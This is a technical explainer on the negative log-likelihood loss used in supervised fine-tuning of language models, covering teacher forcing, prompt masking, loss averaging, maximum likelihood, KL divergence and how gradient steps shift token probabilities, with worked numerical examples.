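# The negative log-likelihood loss in supervised fine-tuning and its effect on a language model's distribution

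## What is supervised fine-tuning, and what does its loss compute?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained language model on prompts paired with target responses. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions, follows instructions or performs some narrower task. For each pair, the training program computes the probability the model assigns to the target response given the prompt, then adjusts the model's parameters to raise it. It does this by minimising the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of that probability.

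A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and a few special markers, all from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

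Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large amount of general text. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), for instance, describes a model pretrained on 25 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text the way such texts usually continue. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may well follow it with similar questions about Germany and then Italy, because lists of questions are common on the web. An SFT dataset would pair the prompt with the target response "The capital of France is Paris."

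SFT uses the same loss function as pretraining, but the data and settings differ, as Lambert explains. Batches are smaller, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is usually one to two orders of magnitude lower. For the open model OLMo 2, the learning rate peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. The SFT data follow a template in which special tokens mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The model learns to stop by being trained to predict the token that ends a response.

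### The loss on one response

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the target response. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the response tokens before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

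Suppose the target response to the question about France is "Paris.", which a tokenizer splits into the name, the full stop and the end marker. Suppose also that the model gives these tokens the following probabilities.

| Token | What comes before it | Probability | Minus natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | the prompt | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| full stop | the prompt, "Paris" | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| end marker | the prompt, "Paris." | 0.8 | 0.223 |
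| Whole response | the prompt | 0.1 | 2.303 |

The three probabilities multiply to 0.1, so sampling from the model would produce exactly this response one time in ten. The loss is ln 10, or 2.303 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which is a mean of 0.768 nats per token. Raising *e* to the mean gives the perplexity, about 2.15, which means the model's average uncertainty equals that of an even choice among 2.15 tokens. Unlike the summed loss, perplexity allows comparison between responses of different lengths. For example, a response of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a loss of 223 nats but a perplexity of only 1.25.

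A token to which the model assigns probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. Each halving of the probability adds another 0.693 nats, with no upper limit, so a single token at 0.001 adds as much loss as 31 tokens at 0.8. How much training can reduce the loss therefore depends on how well the model already predicts the data. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured the mean probability that models assigned to the tokens of training responses before any SFT. On mathematical solutions, it was 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was pretrained with an emphasis on mathematics, and 0.76 for the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B. It was about 0.5 on medical reasoning and about 0.01 on puzzles that involve reading a word drawn in large letters made of smaller characters. A token at 0.81 adds 0.21 nats and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6, so minimizing the same loss requires light corrections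 on one dataset and something close to learning from scratch on another.

Many papers call this quantity the cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy compares a target distribution $q$ over the vocabulary with the model's distribution $p$, and equals $-\sum_v q(v) \log p(v)$. In SFT the target is one-hot, meaning it puts probability 1 on the observed token and 0 on every other, so the sum reduces to the negative log probability of the observed token. Minimising the total over a dataset is maximum likelihood estimation.

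### Teacher forcing

In the second row of the table, the full stop has a probability of 0.25 given that "Paris" comes before it. This probability is the same even if the model would have started its own response with "The", because the training program feeds the model the true earlier tokens of the response. This is called teacher forcing. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) credits it to *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (Williams and Zipser, 1989), a paper on an older kind of network that carries information forward from one time step to the next.

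With teacher forcing, the whole target response is available in advance, so a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, can compute its predictions for every position in one pass, without sampling. During generation, each token the model samples becomes part of the input for the next prediction. People call both procedures "next-token prediction", and Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that conflating them causes much of the confusion about what such models can learn. Because training uses teacher forcing, the loss only measures predictions that follow the beginnings of target responses, so it doesn't cover how the model would continue a response it had started badly, unless the dataset contains one.

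### Why the prompt usually carries no loss

The sum above includes only response tokens. The prompt tokens are part of the model's input and affect every prediction, but the training program multiplies the loss on them by zero, which is called masking. Developers do this because they want the model to learn to answer users, not to predict what users will type. Lambert describes two options for conversations with several turns. Developers can compute the loss on only the final reply, or on all the model's replies while masking only the user's turns.

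Several groups have tested the convention of masking the prompt by giving prompt tokens a weight between 0 (the usual mask) and 1 (full loss, as in pretraining). OpenAI's fine-tuning service once offered such a setting, with a default of 0.01, but removed it in January 2024. In *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter Llama models with ten different weights on three versions of Alpaca, a popular instruction dataset, and scored the sixty models on thirteen benchmarks. The weight had no significant effect on two of the datasets, where responses were several times longer than prompts. They built the third by turning long responses into prompts, so that responses were on average less than a tenth as long as prompts. On this dataset, scores rose with the weight and then fell, and the fitted curve peaked at a weight of about 0.24. The benefit was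 around twenty percentage points on benchmarks that ask for long answers, where weights near 1 worked best, and under two points on multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, found much the same pattern with the full loss on prompts. The gain was largest where prompts were long and responses short, or where training examples were few. On one such dataset, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 1.0, in which a language model judges answers against those of an older OpenAI model, rose from 4.4 to 9.8 percent. On LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples with long responses, the win rate barely changed (33.1 against 32.9). They attribute the gain to reduced overfitting. With the prompt included, the loss ended higher on training data but lower on new data, and the model's outputs overlapped less with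 the training responses. This explanation is plausible, because the ordinary loss covers very few tokens when responses are short.

A larger study points in the same direction, though less firmly than its headline result suggests. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) varied the weights of both prompt and response tokens across fifteen combinations of model and dataset, for a total of 525 training runs. The standard setting, 0 for the prompt and 1 for the response, was never the best on average. Full prompt loss was best in one of the fifteen combinations. The best setting beat the standard one by 6.55 percent on average, but a few gains of up to 20 percent raised that mean, and more than half were under 3 percent. The study also compared one fixed setting with the best of 35, chosen by score on the same benchmarks, so some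 gain would appear by chance alone. Masking the prompt looks like a reasonable default for datasets with long responses, but a questionable one when responses are short or the dataset is very small.

### Averaging over tokens or over responses

Before each update, a training program combines the losses from many responses into one number, and how it combines them affects which responses the model learns most from. For example, one response might have 10 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0 nats per token, and another 990 tokens with a mean loss of 0.5. Averaging over all 1,000 tokens gives 0.505, with 1 percent of the weight on the short response. Averaging within each response first, and then over the two responses, gives 0.75, with half the weight on the short response, so each of its tokens counts 99 times as much as a token of the long one. Over a whole dataset, only weighting every token equally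 agrees with the summed loss defined above.

Software has sometimes made this choice without its users' knowledge. When a batch is too large for memory, the program splits it into smaller pieces, computes a loss on each and combines the results before updating the model. If it averages the loss within each piece and then averages those means, tokens in pieces with fewer tokens get more weight. In the example, with one response in each piece, the program would compute 0.75 even if the user had asked for a token average. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented post-training recipe, attributes most of a performance gap between models trained in different software to this problem. Its developers switched to summing the loss over tokens, which avoids the problem because a sum has no denominator, but requires a different learning rate.

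Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found the fault in three more training packages and measured its effect. Such code comes from pretraining, where every piece of a batch holds the same number of tokens, so the mean of the pieces' means equals the mean over all tokens. Correcting the fault raised the average score of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 48.3 to 49.1, and from 53.4 to 54.0 once they had fixed a more damaging bug in the optimizer. These gains are small, given that scores varied by up to 0.9 points between repeated runs. The effect on training was clearer, with the loss fluctuating much less from step to step after the correction.

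Some developers deliberately change the weighting. According to *Nemotron 3 Super*, a single stage of SFT left NVIDIA's model markedly worse at tasks with long inputs and short outputs. The company therefore trained first with the token average, to teach long reasoning, and then with the average per conversation, so that long outputs would no longer dominate the loss. The second stage restored the lost performance, but it also added new data with very long inputs, so the change in weighting may not explain the whole recovery. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026) describes the same dilemma for a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. Its training samples differ in length by up to a factor of a hundred. The token average let long samples dominate and the sample average encouraged brevity, so the developers chose a weighting in between.

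### What the loss leaves out

The target response is the only information about good behaviour in the formula, so other good answers have no term of their own. "It's Paris" would serve the user just as well as "Paris.", but if the model gives the target a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.303 nats however often it answers "It's Paris". Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) object to the one-hot target for this reason in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*. They argue that in realistic data the observed token is rarely the only valid continuation, since most prompts allow several phrasings or lines of reasoning. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, consider the problem most serious in small datasets, where a few observed responses have to represent every acceptable one. Including several responses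 to each prompt eases the problem, because each response contributes a loss.

The loss also doesn't depend on whether the target is correct. If the target had been "Lyon.", the loss would have been computed the same way, and training would have made "Lyon" more probable. Important and trivial tokens are weighted equally. If the model predicts a wrong digit in a 500-token solution, that digit's term is one of 500, and it adds the same amount to the loss as the term for a misplaced comma when the model gives both target tokens the same probability.

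The loss also has no terms for prompts outside the dataset. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update made for the question about France can change its answers to questions about chemistry or its tone in conversation. The loss does not measure these changes, whether they are improvements or not.

### SFT among the training stages of 2026

In later stages of training, reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on responses it has sampled itself and weights each by a reward, for example from a program that checks the final answer. The SFT loss uses no reward and raises the probability of responses fixed in advance, whether or not the model would have produced them.

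SFT normally comes between pretraining and RL, though recipes have grown more complicated. Lambert traces the development from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, to Tülu 3. InstructGPT's recipe began with SFT on some 10,000 examples, while Tülu 3 used about a million. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a brief round of SFT before a large RL stage and another round afterwards on about 800,000 examples, many of them filtered samples from the RL-trained model. In several 2026 recipes, developers give a model general SFT, train separate specialists from it with more SFT and RL, and then merge the specialists' skills into one model. NVIDIA's pipeline for *Nemotron 3 Super* is closer to the older pattern, with SFT followed by three stages of RL: on tasks with checkable answers, on software engineering and on human preferences.

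SFT usually comes first because RL needs some successful responses to reward. When Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on worked mathematical solutions and then began RL, the model received about 60 percent of the available reward from the start. Methods that mixed SFT and RL from the beginning started near zero and improved slowly.

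## Why is minimising this loss maximum likelihood, and what distribution would be perfect?

Maximum likelihood estimation fits a statistical model to data by choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Applying it to prompts and responses gives the SFT loss.

Suppose a dataset holds $n$ pairs, from $(x^1, y^1)$ to $(x^n, y^n)$. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make the standard assumption that the pairs are independent draws. Each prompt comes from some distribution of prompts, and each response from the data distribution $q(y \mid x)$. Because the draws are independent, the probability of all the responses together is the product of their separate probabilities. A model with parameters $\theta$ therefore gives the observed responses, given their prompts, the probability

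$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(y^i \mid x^i)$$

which statisticians call the likelihood of $\theta$. Each factor is itself a product of token probabilities. The prompts have probabilities too, but SFT does not model them, so they do not depend on $\theta$ and cannot affect which parameters are best.

As with the tokens of one response, taking the logarithm gives a sum. Since the logarithm of a number rises whenever the number does, the parameters that maximise the likelihood also maximise its logarithm. Changing the sign then turns the maximum into a minimum:

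$$\arg\max_\theta \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(y^i \mid x^i) = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y^i \mid x^i) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_\theta(y^i \mid x^i)$$

The last sum is the total NLL over the dataset. Using the logarithm also prevents numerical underflow. A response of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁷, and the product of four such probabilities is too small for a standard double-precision number.

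Dividing the total loss by the number of tokens in the dataset doesn't change which distribution minimises it. Averaging within each response first does change the minimum, because each response's log probability is divided by its length. The best distribution then gives each response a probability proportional to its frequency in the data divided by its length. If a prompt has two equally common responses, one of 10 tokens and one of 990, this distribution gives the short one a probability of 0.99. This is consistent with the short responses that the developers of LLaDA2.0-Uni observed when they averaged per sample.

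### The floor under the loss

The likelihood concerns one particular dataset. To find the distribution that would be perfect, take the average of the loss over all the responses that the data distribution could produce. For a single prompt, adding and subtracting $\log q(y)$ splits this expected loss in two:

$$-\sum_y q(y) \log p(y) = \underbrace{-\sum_y q(y) \log q(y)}_{\text{entropy of } q} + \underbrace{\sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{forward KL divergence}}$$

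The entropy measures how unpredictable the responses are and does not depend on the model. The forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the data distribution.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with true probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their entropy is 1.030 nats. A model that gives them probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has an expected loss of 1.263 nats, so its forward KL divergence is 0.233. Training can remove only this 0.233, because even the true distribution has an expected loss of 1.030. Ten responses with five As, three Bs and two Cs would be *e*^(10 × 0.233) ≈ 10.3 times as probable under the true distribution as under the model.

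A training log doesn't show this split, because the split depends on the unknown probabilities $q$. Chen, Huang and colleagues point out that the KL divergence is therefore impossible to estimate in general, while the loss is an upper bound on it that we can estimate. A loss of 1.263 could come from a poor model of predictable responses or a near-perfect model of unpredictable ones. We can still compare two models on the same new data, because the entropy is the same for both and cancels when we subtract one loss from the other.

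The split also answers part of Xie and colleagues' objection to one-hot targets. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so when one-hot targets are drawn from $q$, the expected loss equals the loss against the average target, which is $q$.

### Why the data distribution is the best answer

The forward KL divergence is never negative. The proof uses the fact that $\ln u \le u - 1$ for every positive $u$, with equality only at $u = 1$. Setting $u = p(y)/q(y)$ and summing over the responses that can occur gives

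$$-\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} \le \sum_y q(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} - 1\right) = \sum_y p(y) - 1 \le 0$$

Equality requires $p(y) = q(y)$ for every response, so the expected loss is lowest only when the model equals the data distribution. A loss is proper if the true distribution minimises its expected value, and strictly proper if no other distribution does, so NLL is strictly proper.

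Reasonable-looking losses can fail this test, including $1 - p$, which Li and colleagues tested as an alternative in *Beyond Log Likelihood*. On the example, a model that matched the data distribution would have an expected loss of 0.62, while a model that always answered A would have an expected loss of 0.5. Always giving the most common answer minimises this loss, so the loss penalises a model for reproducing the variety in the data. Under NLL, the perfect model answers C one time in five, which is how often C appears in the data.

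Other losses are also strictly proper, such as the Brier score, which is based on squared differences between probabilities. NLL has the advantage of needing only the probability of the observed response. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that every proper loss with this property is the logarithm, up to a scaling factor and a term that does not depend on the model. The Brier score of a whole response would require a sum over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ responses of ten tokens alone. A strictly proper loss can also be applied to each token separately, because if the model predicts the right distribution for every next token, the product gives the right distribution over whole responses.

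A perfect model matches the distribution of the process that produced the training responses. If a fifth of the annotators make the same mistake, the perfect model makes it a fifth of the time. Developers can change the target by changing the data. In the example, removing every C would move the ideal probabilities to 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) interprets SFT on filtered responses this way. Keeping only successful responses defines a new distribution concentrated on success, and maximum likelihood then fits the model to it.

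A model close to the data distribution must also be close to it in variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent samples are the same. It proves that the collision probabilities of model and data differ by at most the square root of the forward KL divergence. In the example they are 0.66 and 0.38, so they differ by 0.28, which is within the limit of 0.48. The guarantee is weak for long responses because the divergence adds up over tokens. An excess loss of only 0.001 nats per token comes to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, which makes the limit 1, and no two probabilities can differ by more than that.

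Even an imperfect model's variety is tied to its loss. Dividing the logits of the model with 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 by three would change its probabilities to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and cut its expected loss from 1.263 to 1.040. No further rescaling would lower the loss, and the entropy of the model's distribution would also be 1.040. In general, when no common rescaling of the logits can lower the expected loss, the model's average entropy equals that loss. According to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), a study of training small models to imitate larger ones, language models' average entropy matches their loss after pretraining and SFT, and larger models have lower entropy because their loss is lower. A fall in entropy can therefore reflect better prediction rather than a loss of legitimate variety.

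### The minimum for a finite dataset

In practice, training minimises the loss on the responses in the dataset, so observed frequencies replace true probabilities. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) splits this training loss, as above, into the entropy of the observed frequencies and the KL divergence from them to the model. A model free to choose any probabilities would minimise this loss by matching the observed frequencies of the next token in each context. Thrampoulidis's example is the context "She is excellent at her role as a", which pretraining data might continue with "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother". Short contexts like this recur in a huge corpus, so the frequencies of their continuations reflect how much the next token varies.

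SFT datasets often have one response per prompt. The observed frequencies are then 1 for that response and 0 for all others, so their entropy is zero and so is the lowest possible training loss. The unrestricted minimiser is a point mass, which puts all its probability on the observed response. Suppose the observed answer was A and training moved the model's probabilities to 0.98 for A and 0.01 for each of the other two answers. The training loss would be 0.02 nats, far below the true entropy, but the expected loss on new responses would be 2.31, worse than the earlier model's 1.263.

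Ten responses to the same prompt would do much better. If six were A, three B and one C, the minimiser would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. But about 11 percent of ten-response datasets would contain no C, and their minimiser would give C zero probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Chen, Huang and colleagues call the probability of responses absent from the data "missing mass". Their example is a rare outcome, which a dataset can easily lack unless it has many more examples than one divided by the outcome's probability. The infinite divergence exaggerates the harm, since a model that misses only an outcome with probability 0.01 is right about the other 99 percent.

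Copying frequencies also makes a model less varied than the data on average, even though each frequency is correct on average. For $n$ responses to one prompt, the expected collision probability of the observed frequencies is

$$\sum_y q(y)^2 + \frac{1 - \sum_y q(y)^2}{n}$$

With the example's true value of 0.38, that comes to 1 for one response, 0.442 for ten and 0.386 for a hundred. The small sample causes the shortfall in variety, which vanishes as the sample grows.

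No model with finite parameters reaches these minima exactly, because the softmax gives every token a positive probability. Thrampoulidis analysed gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps that lower the loss, in a model where only the final layer is trained. When two tokens both occur after a context, the difference between their logits converges to a finite value. For frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4, that value is ln 1.5, or about 0.405. The difference between the logits of observed and unobserved tokens grows without limit. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) extends this result to models in which the representation of each context can also vary freely. With one observed response, only the unlimited growth occurs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, object to NLL because training has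 no natural stopping point before all the probability is on the target. They consider this less harmful in pretraining, where the data are far more extensive.

### What keeps real models away from the point mass

A fine-tuned model rarely ends at a point mass for every prompt, for reasons outside the loss. One reason is that all prompts share the same parameters. If "What is the capital of France?" and "Name France's capital" have differently worded target responses, the model learns something about the range of possible wordings, much as if it had seen two responses to one prompt. The result depends on which prompts the model treats as similar, and the loss does not specify this.

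Another reason is that fine-tuning begins from the base model's distribution and moves it by small steps, so with limited training much of the old distribution remains. This can leave the model either too varied or too narrow. Skobelev and colleagues split the expected gap in collision probability into three parts: the variance between repeated trainings, the square of the average error, and a term for how the average error overlaps with the data distribution. The first two always lower variety, but the overlap term can raise it, for instance when the starting distribution is more even than the data. To test this, they trained 100 small transformers from random parameters at each of 100 dataset sizes, using an artificial language with known probabilities. The models were more varied than the language on the smallest datasets and less varied on most of the larger ones. They conclude that the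 loss has no built-in tendency towards either error.

Developers also stop training early. During a single pass through independently drawn data, every example is new to the model, so each update is on average a step down the expected loss, whose minimum is the full data distribution. Training begins to follow the loss on that particular dataset, whose minimum is a set of point masses on the training examples, only when examples repeat. How close the model gets to that minimum then depends on the number of passes and the learning rate. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained models on their own correct answers for two or ten passes at two learning rates. The loss had the same minimum in all these runs, but at the lower rate of 10⁻⁵ the models did not reach the target-task accuracy of runs at 10⁻⁴, even with more passes.

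Nothing in the loss keeps the model near its starting point. The base model does not appear in the entropy or the KL divergence, so the ideal minimiser does not depend on where training starts. RL objectives, by contrast, often include a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Some developers add weight decay to SFT, but it usually shrinks the parameters towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values.

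### Mode-covering and mode-seeking

The KL divergence is not symmetric. SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, which averages over responses from the data. The reverse KL divergence, $\sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, averages over responses from the model, and RL with a penalty for moving away from a reference model can be written as minimising a reverse KL divergence. Many papers call the forward direction mode-covering and the reverse direction mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution, such as a common type of answer. The two directions compare as follows on the three-answer example.

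| Model's probabilities for A, B and C | Expected loss | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.030 | 0 | 0 |
| one third each | 1.099 | 0.069 | 0.070 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.263 | 0.233 | 0.197 |
| 1, 0, 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.693 |

The labels come from the last row. If the model gives B no probability, B's term is infinite in the forward divergence but zero in the reverse. The reverse divergence still penalises this collapse, because the probability taken from B and C has to go to A, and A's term then raises the total to 0.693. Both divergences are therefore still lowest at the full distribution, and *TMPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, goes too far in concluding that a model can collapse to a single mode without penalty under the reverse divergence. Pinsker's inequality, which limits the error in any single probability to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, also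 holds in both directions, although the same paper uses it as a guarantee of variety that the reverse direction lacks. Only the forward direction rules out a model that can never produce some response in the data.

The labels fit best when the model is too simple to match the data. Suppose the data have two equal bell-shaped peaks, centred at −3 and 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the model can only be a single bell curve. Minimising the forward divergence gives a curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 3.16, which covers both peaks but has 28 times the data's density at the midpoint. Minimising the reverse divergence puts the curve on one peak. Covering both peaks can therefore place probability where there are almost no data. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) warns of such diffuse distributions in models with limited capacity.

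Language models are far more flexible than a bell curve. When GX-Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a model that could set each outcome's probability freely, it matched a target with several peaks under either divergence. *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) found neither mode-seeking nor its opposite when language models learned from larger ones. Both divergences led to the same result after enough passes through the data, though Wu and colleagues add that developers seldom train for so long. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the equivalence needs a large enough model and exact optimisation, conditions rarely met in practice. The direction of the divergence therefore mainly affects the path training takes and where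 the model is when training stops.

"Covering" here means covering the modes of the training data, which may not include every good response or everything the base model could already do. Lambert notes that the labels might lead one to expect SFT to preserve earlier abilities better than RL. Chen, Razin and colleagues tested this idea with bell curves, using one peak for old knowledge and another for a new task, and training only towards the new peak. They measured how much the model's overlap with the old peak had fallen once its overlap with the new one had risen by 0.9. When the model was a single curve, the overlap with the old peak fell by 0.64 with the forward divergence and 0.70 with the reverse, which matches that expectation. When the model had two curves, one already on the old peak, the overlap fell by 0.12 with the forward divergence, while the reverse left the old peak largely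 intact. The forward divergence did not penalise the model for moving away from the old peak, because no training data came from it. For the same reason, an SFT dataset with one response per prompt gives the model only one mode per prompt to cover.

### When maximum likelihood is optimal

Statisticians value maximum likelihood because the estimate converges to the true distribution as data accumulate, and because in large samples no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance. These results hold only if the examples are independent draws from the distribution of interest, some setting of the parameters reproduces that distribution, the sample is large relative to the number of parameters, and the optimiser finds the minimum.

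SFT is furthest from meeting the condition on sample size. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on the roughly 1,000 examples of LIMA has about seven million parameters for each example, so we can conclude little about the result from large-sample theory. It is also doubtful that the examples are independent, since a few annotators or a single stronger model often write all the responses. Developers also choose the prompts, which may differ from what users will ask. When developers stop training early, they deliberately violate the condition on the optimiser.

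It is harder to judge whether some parameter setting reproduces the data distribution. Chen, Huang and colleagues assume that one does, and list this among their simplifications. If none does, maximum likelihood with unlimited data selects the distribution with the smallest forward KL divergence among those the model can represent. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that the quality of generated text can then worsen as the text gets longer.

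The classical results also don't account for prior knowledge. Li and colleagues argue in *Beyond Log Likelihood* that NLL is the right choice for training from scratch, but that fine-tuning starts from a model with relevant knowledge and may use noisy targets thousands of tokens long. A Bayesian estimate would add a term for the base model's existing knowledge. For example, a penalty on the squared distance from the pretrained parameters corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on them. Plain SFT uses this knowledge only through its starting point, so it gives full weight to a target token that a usually reliable model rates as very improbable, even if the token is the annotator's mistake.

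## How does one training step move probability?

At each step of gradient descent, the training program computes the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter and moves the parameter a small distance downhill. A language model has billions of parameters, but they affect the loss only through the logits, so we can begin with one position in a response and treat its logits as the only parameters. If the target is token $k$, the loss at that position is

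$$L = -\log p_k = -z_k + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The first term has a slope of −1 in the target's logit and 0 in every other. The second has a slope of $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ in any logit $z_i$, which is just $p_i$. Adding the two gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i \quad (i \neq k)$$

The gradient with respect to the logits is the model's distribution minus the one-hot target. A step of size $\eta$ raises the target's logit by $\eta(1 - p_k)$, where $p_k$ is the target's probability, and lowers every other logit by $\eta$ times its own probability, so the sum of the logits doesn't change.

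*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, by Li and colleagues, uses an example with four tokens, the third of which is the target. The numbers below are for a step size of 1.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (target) | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Change in logit | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Probability after | 0.261 | 0.217 | 0.434 | 0.088 |

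Each probability in the last row is the old probability multiplied by *e* raised to its logit change, then divided by the sum of these products (1.026) so that the row adds up to 1. The loss on the target falls from 1.609 to 0.835 nats. Real learning rates apply to parameters rather than logits and usually produce much smaller changes per step.

A token's logit can fall without its probability falling, because the softmax divides by a sum over all tokens. For a small step, the change in a token's log probability is approximately its own logit change minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit changes. In the example this average is −0.1, the same as token 4's logit change, so a very small step would leave token 4's probability almost unchanged. When the model is confident in a wrong token, unlikely wrong tokens can gain probability. Starting from probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and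 0.01, with the last token as the target, a step of size 1 gives 0.770, 0.173 and 0.057. The second token's probability nearly doubles although its logit fell, because the first token's logit fell ten times as far.

### Two objections, and the average over the data

Li and colleagues describe the step as a flow of logits from the alternatives to the target. In the example, 0.4 comes from token 1, 0.3 from token 2 and 0.1 from token 4. They object that the step lowers the logit of every alternative, even sensible ones. If the training text is "I like coffee", the step at "coffee" lowers the logit of "tea", though "tea" would also be a good continuation. The higher the probability the model assigns to "tea", the more its logit falls.

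The example also illustrates their objection that training has no natural stopping point. If we repeat the step, the target's probability reaches 0.90 after eight steps and 0.99 after about 75. The steps shrink but never reach zero, so the alternatives keep losing probability. Li and colleagues link both problems to less varied answers and the loss of pretrained knowledge, and they propose a loss function called GEM that takes probability mostly from the most likely alternatives.

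Both objections concern a step on one observed token, and the picture changes when we average over the data. As Xie and colleagues note, the gradient of the cross-entropy for any target distribution is the model's distribution minus that target. Suppose the next token in some context follows the data distribution $q$. Token $i$ is then the target with probability $q_i$, in which case its logit rises by $\eta(1 - p_i)$, and otherwise its logit falls by $\eta p_i$. The expected change is

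$$\eta\left[q_i(1 - p_i) - (1 - q_i)p_i\right] = \eta(q_i - p_i)$$

The expected step is the data distribution minus the model distribution, and it is zero once they match. If people write "tea" in this context three times in ten and the model gives it a probability of 0.3, its logit rises by 0.7 in three cases and falls by 0.3 in the other seven, so the changes sum to zero. The decreases when the text has "coffee" instead keep the probability of "tea" from rising above 0.3. If "tea" were more common than the model predicts, its logit would rise on average.

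Probability stops moving on average once the model's distribution matches the data distribution. Individual steps still change the model, so it keeps fluctuating around the match unless the learning rate shrinks. This is one reason developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training.

This answer depends on the data containing both drinks. In SFT the context is the whole prompt plus all the earlier tokens of the response, so after the first few tokens almost every context is unique, unlike the short, recurring contexts of a pretraining corpus. As long as the examples are new, the expected step still points towards $q$. On repeated passes, however, a unique context is followed by the same token every time, and the step is zero only when that token has all the probability. Li and colleagues' objections therefore apply fully to repeated training on contexts with one or very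 few observed continuations, and much less to the loss in general.

### Why unlikely tokens dominate the update

The target's logit rises in proportion to $1 - p$, so a target token with a probability of 0.01 gets 99 times the push of one at 0.99. The slope of $-\log p$ with respect to $p$ is $-1/p$, which is large for an unlikely token. The slope of $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1 - p)$, which is small for the same token. Multiplying the two slopes cancels the factors of $p$ and leaves $-(1 - p)$. With squared error, the factor of $p$ would remain, so an unlikely target would get hardly any push.

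If the model gives 95 tokens of a 100-token response a probability of 0.98 each and the other five a probability of 0.05 each, the 95 predictable tokens contribute a total push of 1.9 (95 × 0.02). The five surprising tokens contribute 4.75 (5 × 0.95), or 71 percent of the whole.

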